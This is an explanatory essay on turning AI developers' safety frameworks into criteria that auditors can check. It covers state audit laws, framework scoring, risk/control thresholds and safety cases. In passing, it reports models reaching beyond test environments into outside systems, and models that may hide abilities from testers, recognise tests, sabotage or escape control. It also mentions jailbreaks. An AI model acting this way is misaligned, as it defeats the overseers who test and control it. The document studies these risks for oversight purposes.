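# Turning AI Developers' Safety Commitments into Criteria an Auditor Can Check

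## Safety frameworks, audits and what an auditor needs

A safety framework is a document in which a frontier developer, a company whose AI models are among the most capable of the day, sets out how it will test those models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks address catastrophic risks rather than everyday errors. They most often cover models that help someone build a biological weapon, help attackers break into critical infrastructure, or automate AI research.

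METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. Sixteen companies promised to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. All twelve describe measures against the misuse of a released model. Only nine contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Nine give conditions for holding back a release, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities when testing it. An auditor would therefore have to check different commitments at different developers.

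Developers' safety commitments began as voluntary, but they are becoming legal obligations for the largest companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. New York and Illinois have passed laws so similar that DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's client note, describes an emerging de facto national standard. State attorneys general can now enforce some commitments that companies once made voluntarily on their websites.

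### One commitment taken apart

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a typical commitment. Under Version 2, which METR excerpts, a model counts as "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must have "robust and effective safeguards" that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An outsider would have questions about each of the commitment's four parts.

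| Part | OpenAI's commitment | What an outsider would have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model gives novices meaningful help with a known threat | How much help is meaningful? |
| Test | Evaluations that draw out the model's abilities in order to detect the threshold | Which result shows that the model has reached it? |
| Safeguard | "Robust and effective" protections | Robust against what sort of attacker? |
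| Decision | No release until the protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk | How much risk may remain, and who decides? |

A higher level, "Critical", covers abilities that create an unprecedented kind of threat. At this level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

The looseness is partly deliberate. Microsoft's framework uses qualitative thresholds because, the company says, they "offer important flexibility" while the understanding of frontier risks is still at an early stage. xAI and Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks instead. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining risk tiers that "are measurable".

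### What an audit is, and what makes a criterion suitable

An audit is an independent examination of a claim against criteria, ending in a stated conclusion. It involves the party making the claim (here the developer), the party checking it, and the people who will rely on the conclusion, such as customers, regulators and the public. An evaluation, by contrast, is a test of a model. A good result can serve as evidence in an audit, but it cannot show by itself whether the developer kept its commitments.

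Few organisations today are equipped both to attest to compliance and to assess frontier models. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a newspaper column by James and Chase Malackowski, who founded a company that sells AI assurance, reviews the candidates. Large accounting firms know how to check an organisation against a set of controls, but they would have to add expertise in frontier models to their methods. Specialist evaluation labs have that expertise, but they test models rather than attest to compliance, and many have research relationships with the companies they would examine.

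Whoever does the work needs criteria, the benchmarks against which to judge the claim. Accountants have thought about this for a long time. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes standards that accountants in many countries follow, lists five marks of suitable criteria in ISAE 3000, its standard for assurance work outside historical financial statements:

- Relevance: the criteria produce information that helps the people relying on it to make a decision.
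- Completeness: they leave out nothing that could reasonably change that decision.
- Reliability: different auditors who apply them in similar circumstances reach reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: they do not tilt the result in anyone's favour.
- Understandability: the intended readers can follow the result.

The phrase "meaningful human oversight" fails on reliability because competent auditors could apply it differently to the same facts. Illinois's new AI law counts a model's cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without such oversight. NetChoice (2026), a trade association that opposed the bill, asked legislators whether a human must then review every decision or every tenth, or whether remote monitoring would be enough. Suppose an AI agent ran overnight while an engineer had the power to stop it but never looked at the screen. One auditor could call the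 oversight meaningful because the engineer could have stepped in, and another could call it absent because the engineer wasn't watching. NetChoice had an interest in making the wording look hopeless, but the ambiguity exists regardless of its motives.

One could repair the phrase by requiring, for instance, that a named person approve each action that changes an outside system. Two auditors with the same logs would then agree. But a tired employee who clicks "approve" four hundred times a night would satisfy the rule, so readers would learn little from the audit about whether anyone was in control. The new wording makes the audit more reliable but somewhat less relevant, and much of the argument over how exact safety commitments should be is about whether that tradeoff is worthwhile.

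### Three questions an auditor may face

"Audit the safety framework" can mean at least three different jobs.

The conduct question is whether the company did what it said. The auditor lists the promises in the framework and looks for records of each one. Did the tests take place before the release? Did the people with authority to approve the release sign the decision, and did they have the test results when they signed? Did the controls on access to the model's weights (the files that contain the trained model) work all year, or only in the week of the inspection? Auditors of companies' internal controls already do this sort of work, which requires access and patience more than a theory of AI risk.

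The threshold question is whether the company judged its model's capability level correctly. Suppose OpenAI tests a model, concludes that it falls short of "High" and releases it without the extra safeguards. That conclusion can be wrong even if the paperwork is perfect, because the tests were too easy or the testers did not get the model to show all it could do. The auditor therefore has to know which results would show that the model has reached the threshold and which would show that it has not. A lot of evidence does neither, and an auditor who finds only inconclusive evidence cannot honestly endorse a claim that the model is below the threshold.

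Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the question is whether the company's filters, limits on who may use the model and security around its weights are enough. Logs can establish that a filter ran all year, but not whether it would have stopped a determined attacker. Judging that requires agreement on how strong an attacker the filter must withstand and how much risk may remain.

A vaguely worded promise makes the conduct question depend on the safeguards question. If a developer promises to carry out a named test before each release, the auditor can answer the conduct question without judging the safeguards. But OpenAI promises that safeguards will sufficiently minimise a risk, and an auditor cannot confirm that the company kept that promise without deciding what is sufficient. The auditor then has to answer the safeguards question, whether or not anybody hired them to.

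An auditor can avoid judging whether safeguards are sufficient by checking only that the company's own decision-makers judged them sufficient and wrote down their reasons. This is a legitimate finding, and it would catch a company that skipped the step. But a customer who reads that an independent auditor found the developer in compliance will probably assume the auditor judged the safeguards sufficient.

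### Illinois's audit duty

Legislators and officials ordered audits in 2026 while this was still unsettled. Illinois was the first American state to do so, with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it. California and New York already had laws on published frameworks and incident reports, but neither state's law requires an audit.

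The law covers "catastrophic risk", which the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few listed behaviours, such as expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon.

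From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer, which the Act defines by computing power and revenue, must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary, and it must keep the full report for the life of the model plus five years. A developer that skips the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

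Lawyers disagree on how much the audit covers. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of the developer's obligations under the whole Act, as does the law firm Cooley in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). DLA Piper quotes the audit clause and reads it as covering only the section on frameworks. On that reading, the audit could leave out duties elsewhere in the Act, perhaps including the internal channel for whistleblowers. DLA Piper also points out that the auditor must assess the developer's "internal controls" in detail although the Act does not define the term, and that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report.

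The most awkward requirement is that the auditor work in line with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The phrase comes from accounting, where it refers to established rules on how an auditor plans the work, gathers evidence and reports. NetChoice argued in May that no such standards exist for the safety of frontier models, and neither does certification or licensing for auditors. It concluded that companies could not comply, and asked legislators to drop the audit or at least commission a study first. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, said he saw nothing to stop "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", as CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports. Senators then amended the bill to clarify who may audit and what the audit should include, and voted for it almost unanimously. A representative of the industry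 group TechNet still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

Malackowski and Malackowski draw the opposite conclusion from the same gap. They write that the law "describes a profession that does not exist", but argue that such professions usually begin this way. Underwriters Laboratories opened in Chicago in 1894 because insurers would not take manufacturers' word that electrical goods were safe, and testing methods developed in response to the demand for independent checks. The Malackowskis' company stands to gain from demand for such checks, much as NetChoice's members stand to gain from avoiding them.

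NetChoice's claim of impossibility is too strong for part of the work. An accounting firm could check today whether a developer published its framework, reviewed it within the year and reported serious incidents within the Act's 72 hours. NetChoice has a better case on the threshold and safeguards questions, where more than auditing standards is missing. Financial auditors rely on auditing standards, which govern how they audit, and on accounting principles, which define a correct set of accounts. Illinois borrowed the name of the first but has no equivalent of the second, beyond the Act's own list of duties and whatever the developer wrote in its framework. The company under audit therefore supplies many of the criteria for its own audit, which also raises a doubt about neutrality.

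Cooley still expects the audits to go well beyond checking records. It thinks developers will have to support their judgements about catastrophic risk with evidence and show that their safeguards work. It adds that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators". A company that worries about this has a reason to make fewer and weaker promises in its framework.

Two members of Congress from different parties have circulated a draft bill that would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar scheme.

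### The White House accord

The nearer deadline is federal and is not backed by law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short document titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that the signing followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems.

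webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of control that the signatories accepted. Each company runs internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks and to unintended access to outside systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks this independently. A committee of independent board members receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

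The outside party has to judge whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This measures the company's conduct against its own intentions, so a developer with modest intentions could pass easily. The choice between an "auditor" and an "evaluator" also matters. One company could meet the commitment with an accounting firm's opinion on its procedures and another with a lab's tests of its model, and the public would have trouble comparing the two.

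The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and it will aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance. The December list of companies includes SpaceX in place of xAI, which was on the September list. Elon Musk runs both.

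On this timetable, the auditors are in place a month before the standards. This could help, because an auditor who is present while a company drafts its standards can object to wording that nobody could check. But an auditor who helped write the standards would later be judging its own work. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that misses the dates in the timetable faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but officials had announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

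### Four lines for a draft criterion

To turn a commitment into something an auditor can check, a drafter has to write four lines: the criterion (what must be true), the evidence (what the auditor looks at), the test (how the auditor decides whether the criterion is met), and the remaining judgement (what no rule will decide). In the last line, the drafter has to show how much of the original vagueness is left.

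An easy duty is a good first test. The Illinois law requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must include the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators.

- Criterion: for every new frontier model deployed during the year, the developer published a transparency report containing each item on the Act's list, no later than the moment of deployment.
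- Evidence: the developer's release log, server or billing records of the first outside use of each model, and a dated copy of each report from a public web archive.
- Test: compile the list of models from the usage records instead of the developer's announcements. For each model, compare the time of first use with the time of publication and tick off the items. One late or incomplete report is a deviation.
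- Remaining judgement: whether a changed version of an older model is "substantially modified" and so needs its own report, and whether the summary of a risk assessment is a fair one.

Two auditors applying these lines independently would nearly always agree. The instruction about usage records matters because a developer that forgot to report a model might also have left it off its own list. Auditors still have to use some judgement, but it is narrow enough to describe in one sentence of the report.

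OpenAI's promise about safeguards is much harder to fit into the same four lines. The criterion can repeat the framework's words, and the evidence might be the results of attacks on the safeguards and the signed decision to release. But the test line stays blank until somebody states how much risk may remain and how to measure it. Until then, the line for remaining judgement has to cover the whole promise.

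## The case for writing exact criteria now

Some researchers and campaigners want someone to write the exact criteria before the audits begin. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, examined the frameworks of twelve companies and concluded that vague commitments make it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do, judge whether its planned response would be adequate, or find out later whether it kept its word.

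Vague wording also hides a decision that the company makes anyway. A developer that releases a model with certain safeguards has accepted whatever risk remains, even if its framework gives no figure. If the figure is in writing, outsiders can dispute it and notice when the company changes it. For example, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. Stelling and colleagues could not have pointed this out, or noted that xAI's model Grok 4 exceeds the draft's thresholds for cyber attack, if the draft had been vague.

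The argument for writing exact criteria now, before the science improves, is that some of the possible harms might be impossible to undo, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model escaping human control. Aviation and nuclear power improved their safety practices gradually by learning from accidents, but AI regulators may not get that chance. Stelling and colleagues add that competition pushes companies towards speed, and that an advanced model might hide its abilities from the people testing it.

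### From seven criteria to sixty-five

In 2024, when only four companies had published frameworks, Alaga and colleagues proposed a way to grade them in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. Their seven criteria fall into three groups, which roughly cover whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company will follow it, and whether outsiders can tell. The criteria come with 21 indicators, most of them questions for the grader. Under "robustness", for instance, the grader asks whether the framework has safety margins and uses several methods to assess and reduce risk, and whether the company stress-tests it and keeps it up to date. The grader then marks the framework on each criterion from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard").

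Outside researchers could apply the rubric through a survey or a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons and then grade again. An auditor with access to confidential documents and key staff could also use it. Alaga and colleagues acknowledged that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively and that graders might therefore score inconsistently. "Robust" is about as hard to apply as "adequate". The rubric also contains no sample commitments, so a company graded D would not learn what wording merits a B.

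Stelling and colleagues built on the rubric by replacing its broad qualities with 65 narrower criteria, each with a checklist. They took the criteria from a 2025 proposal by Siméon Campos and colleagues, which adapts risk management from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. Campos also worked on the scoring study. One criterion is whether the framework states the maximum risk of each kind that the company is willing to accept. A company could express this as economic damage for cyber attacks and as a number of deaths for biological weapons, or describe a scenario in words.

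The scores run from 0% for a criterion the framework never mentions to 100% for exemplary treatment, with fixed steps between. Meta scored 75% on the criterion about acceptable risk because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either half of the phrase. A firm promise such as "we will" scores higher than a discretionary one such as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total, and within each dimension the researchers weighted the criteria by their own view of what matters most.

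The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on their research, governance and testing as well as their frameworks. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic received the highest grade, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. An index like this covers more of what a company does, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know which sentence of a framework to rewrite.

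### What the 65 criteria turned up

Anthropic scored highest of the twelve with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

| Dimension | What the criteria look for | Median | Best company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways of finding risks and tracing how they lead to harm | 16% | OpenAI, 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | A stated limit on risk, with measurable thresholds | 17% | OpenAI, 28% |
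| Risk treatment | Precise safeguards, and checks that they keep working | 21% | Anthropic, 41% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks, and what the company publishes | 20% | Anthropic, 49% |

The worst results were on items an auditor would badly need. No company scored above 10% on stating a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for risk, mostly because they used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". None stated its acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Every company scored zero on promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators, and none scored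 above 10% on looking for kinds of risk nobody has yet identified.

Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. To find out what is already feasible, they calculated that an imaginary company that copied the best provision on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. The true figure is probably higher, because they gave this company 28% for risk analysis, the same as OpenAI's score. On one item in that dimension, G42, a developer based in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% and OpenAI 10%, so a company that borrowed from both should do better than OpenAI alone.

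Two other facts affect how far the ranking can be trusted. SaferAI, which produced the study, helped G42 write the framework that came third. Anthropic's scores are for a version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026, when it moved away from fixed levels.

### Pairing an indicator with a control

The most useful part of the method for an auditor would be a pair of thresholds. One is set on a key risk indicator, a measurable proxy for the level of risk, such as a model's success rate on a test. The other is set on a key control indicator, a measurable proxy for how well a safeguard works. If the model reaches the first threshold, the safeguards must reach the second, or the company pauses development or deployment until they do.

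A pair for cyber attacks might look like this. The 1% limit is an example from Stelling and colleagues, and the other figures are only illustrative.

- Risk: someone with little skill uses the model to break into a well-defended company's network and steal its most valuable data.
- Indicator: the model completes a simulated attack of this kind, without human help, in at least two of ten attempts.
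- Control: fewer than 1% of attempts to get past the model's safeguards succeed.
- Safety margin: the company applies the control as soon as the model succeeds once in ten attempts.
- If the control fails: the company does not release the model.

An auditor with this pair could fill in the test line by repeating both measurements and comparing the results with the two thresholds. Justifying the 1% is harder. Stelling and colleagues want the company to show, using a model of how an attack would unfold, that meeting the control keeps the remaining risk below its limit. To do that, the company must estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how often, and how much damage each successful attack would do.

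A criterion can contain a number and still be vague if it doesn't state the unit. A 1% limit on the "jailbreak success rate" (a jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) could mean that at most 1% of tries succeed, or that at most 1% of attackers succeed after a week of trying. The second rule is far stricter. If 1% of tries succeed and the tries are independent, an attacker who makes a hundred of them has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

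Some frameworks already contain one half of a pair, either the risk indicator or the control. OpenAI has a numerical indicator for AI that speeds up AI research: a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind is strong on controls. It ties its capability thresholds to security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation, and gives reasons for each match. It scored 50% for explaining why a pair keeps the remaining risk acceptable, the highest of the twelve companies, nine of which scored 10% or less. A pair for biological weapons would also need a number for uplift.

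### Government hazard levels

Stelling and colleagues assess thresholds that companies write for themselves, but several American groups think the government should write them. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a blueprint that makes binding federal standards the "keystone". Officials would draw on industry practice, the government's own technical analysis and independent experts to write the standards, and would revise them periodically. Government examiners would check compliance. In September, ARI and more than a dozen other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, urged Senate leaders to have the government set mandatory standards and to require independent audits.

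*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 proposal that names no author or organisation, makes the most specific version of this case. It starts from the lack of a "common measuring stick" for AI. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, each with its own safeguards, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels for laboratories. Under the proposal, the federal standards institute NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would create a similar scale for AI. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, along with a plan for implementing them.

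Federal examiners would then work inside the leading developers, with full access to their facilities and models, and test whether the safeguards match each model's level. The unsigned proposal says that without standards "nothing else works", because regulators cannot set requirements, examiners have nothing to enforce, and courts are less certain about liability. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also puts definitions early. Of the ten gaps it lists in AI regulation, the first is "Define the harms and acceptable risks" and the third is independent verification.

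Six months is very fast compared with the timelines in the bills now before Congress. The draft SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Hashim considers the delay the bill's biggest problem. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

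The agencies could probably agree on a scale written in words within six months. Deciding which level a model belongs to would take longer, and the proposal includes no test for this. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, raised this difficulty in June about another federal plan that depended on evaluations of severe risks and outside audits. It objected that the necessary methods "do not yet exist" and that the plan compressed several years of work into single sentences.

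### Objections and replies

A document's score measures what a company promises, which may be more or less than what it does. xAI promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Another company might have strong controls that it never describes. Stelling and colleagues accept both points, and also that a company could score well with a threshold set too high to catch anything. They reply that outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits, and that precise promises give auditors something to compare with the company's records. This is a good reason to write precise promises, but it also means that Anthropic's score of 34% is weak evidence of how safe its models are.

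Graders may also disagree. On the 65 criteria, the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is blurry. Two researchers split the initial scoring, two others reviewed every score, and the team revised until little disagreement remained. They were also unusually open, publishing their reasons, with quotations, for all 780 scores so readers can judge for themselves. But agreement reached through discussion is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement between auditors who score separately. Stelling and colleagues can fairly answer that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous language in the frameworks, which they want companies to remove.

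A harder problem is that an exact number may be wrong. Defenders of exact criteria reply that a company that writes down no number still relies on an unwritten one, which nobody can correct. They would add safety margins and revise the figures as evidence comes in. The study's results suggest that exact criteria work better in some areas than in others. Companies can already be exact about governance and timing. Naver, a South Korean developer, promises to test its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, which auditors could easily check. Risk analysis scored lowest, even when only the best provisions were counted, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that it may need methods that researchers are still developing. The British government's AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) does not ask for mandatory requirements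 and describes a slower route, in which developers and governments first establish best practice that could later inform formal standards.

Companies can also game exact numbers. If a company knows its safeguards must stop 99% of a published list of attacks, it can train its filters on that list, pass the test, and remain open to an attack invented the following week. A company that chooses its own threshold can set it just above the level it expects its next model to reach. It can also make impressive promises mainly for its reputation, which Stelling and colleagues admit public scoring may encourage.

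Supporters of exact criteria answer that vague terms are at least as easy to game, and that outsiders are less likely to notice when it happens. The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored include clauses that let the company judge its safeguards against competitors' practices. Anthropic's clause allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer already had an equally dangerous model without them. If every company had such a clause, one company's lapse could weaken the standards of all the others without anyone breaking a promise. Supporters would also take the choice of threshold away from the companies and let examiners test the models directly instead of relying on the companies' reports.

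The reply is persuasive about thresholds that companies set themselves, but weaker about training to the test, because examiners would have to keep some of their attacks secret and change them often. Two examiners with different secret attacks could then reach different verdicts on the same model, which is the inconsistency that exact criteria are supposed to prevent. Examiners can also grow too close to the companies they inspect. ARI would bring in private verifiers only once there is a market for them that can "resist capture", but government examiners who spend years in a developer's offices could face the same pressure.

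## The case for open terms and argued safety cases

Anthropic wrote exact testing rules into the first safety framework, in 2023, and has since removed most of them. Its reasons amount to a detailed case that the science cannot yet support fixed tests, and that developers should instead argue that their models are safe enough and let outsiders judge the argument.

### What Anthropic used to fix in advance

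Under the 2023 framework, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain level of ability, it would put in place a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of version 3.0, the company defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in later. The framework also fixed some details of testing, requiring staff to test every three months, use 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities, and keep a sixfold buffer between current models and the threshold.

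These rules were specific enough for breaches to be identified. In its record of changes to the framework, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses from the first year. One round of tests finished three days late. Staff replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the framework. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. An auditor would probably have caught the three-day delay first, though it mattered least. The missing buffer mattered more, but diligence could not have fixed it, because Anthropic had no technique for predicting the buffer with confidence.

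Anthropic responded by loosening the rules, according to the change log in its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). From October 2024, staff no longer had to use tests chosen in advance, but they had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic explained that predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger warranted, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

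Version 3.0, published in February 2026, went much further. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research institute GovAI, sets out the differences.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or release dangerous models without safeguards that kept risk acceptable, unless competitors lacked equivalent ones | Anthropic promises to delay only in a few situations, such as having a clear lead with an extremely capable model |
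| Safeguards for future models | Levels for two steps beyond current abilities, the higher ones poorly defined | Safeguards for the next step only |
| Security against state attackers | Anthropic's own commitment | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Existing safeguards (ASL-3) | In force | Still in force |

Anthropic now describes what any frontier developer should be able to show, rather than defining further levels. If a model could help people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons, its developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard, but it promises unconditionally only to maintain or improve its existing protections. It meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so an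 auditor working under a state law may spend more time on that document.

### Why Anthropic changed its approach

Anthropic's main reason for leaving terms open is that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards the model will then need.

Anthropic learned this mainly from biology. Its models came to pass most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic calls this situation the "zone of ambiguity". It had the same trouble with AI research, where ruling out that a model had crossed a threshold required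 judgements "more subjective than we would like".

Suppose the framework had set a pass mark of 80% on one of those biology tests. The model would have passed, Anthropic would have added its safeguards (as it did anyway, as a precaution), and every auditor would have agreed that it had kept its commitment. But applying the exact rule would not have shown whether the model was dangerous, and Anthropic would have had only weak evidence for persuading other companies or governments to act. A harder test might have let a dangerous model through. Tests also saturate, which means that models score too close to the top for the test to distinguish between them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog rud.is, reports that this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research by August 2026.

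Anthropic objects to fixed lists of safeguards on similar grounds. It keeps a list for the abilities it already knows about, but found writing one for future abilities "overly rigid".

Anthropic's remaining reasons concern competition and incentives. It argues that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Some safeguards may also be beyond any single company. RAND describes security that could stop the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained the thinking in a post, and Williams and Freund summarise the incentive problem. Under the old framework, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could have forced Anthropic into very costly safeguards or a pause. This gave the company a motive not to declare it, which could have misled everyone else about the risk.

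These last two reasons justify open wording less than they appear to. Competition is a reason not to promise a unilateral pause, but a company could drop that promise and still state exactly when it considers a threshold crossed. A motive to deny the crossing does the most harm when the threshold is vague, because people can talk themselves out of an ambiguous result more easily than out of a number. The case for open terms therefore depends mostly on how good current measurements are.

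### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each. A short, invented case for releasing a model might look like this:

- Claim: public access to this model will not make people with basic scientific training significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with a biological weapon.
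- Argument: this holds if the filters block dangerous help, if such people cannot reliably get round the filters, and if nobody can reach the model without passing through them.
- Evidence on blocking: the results of running the filters on a large set of dangerous requests.
- Evidence on evasion: what hired attackers achieved in several weeks, and how much skill it took.
- Evidence on coverage: a list of every route to the model, checked against traffic logs.
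- Known limits: real attackers may be more patient than hired ones.

A reviewer judges whether each piece of evidence supports its step and whether the steps together support the claim, with no set pass mark. Because this case needs all three steps, a reviewer who is 90% confident in each, with independent doubts, should be only about 73% confident in the whole case.

Real safety cases are much longer. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the company's trial run. Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and the riskier ones it uses only internally. Each report must assess the risk left after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. A pure safety case argues that the risk is low, but in a Risk Report Anthropic may also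 conclude that the risk is high, and it promises to say so if it does.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out eight numbered claims. Misalignment here means a model acting on harmful aims that its developers did not intend. One claim is that severe misalignment is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour without anyone having noticed. Anthropic gives four kinds of support: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. A flaw in one of these would only weaken the claim, whereas a flaw in any step of the invented case would break that case. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

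### How a reviewer can find against one

A reviewer can show that a fact in the case is wrong. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. As a result, Anthropic changed its February verdict on known weapons for the worse, though it still rated the risk no higher than "low". A discovery like this would make the coverage step in the invented case fail, however good the filters were. A reviewer who had only the written argument would probably have missed the gap, because finding it requires access to logs.

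Accurate facts can also fail to support a claim. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also found that the argument ignored the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

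METR thus rejected the argument and told the company what to fix, even though it had no numerical threshold to apply. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence had accumulated since the model's release, including METR's own tests. In its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by the same model, METR (2026) likewise accepted the overall conclusion but called several smaller claims weak. It admitted that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A developer deciding whether to release a model does not have that evidence yet, so a case that reviewers can accept only with it was probably too weak to justify the release.

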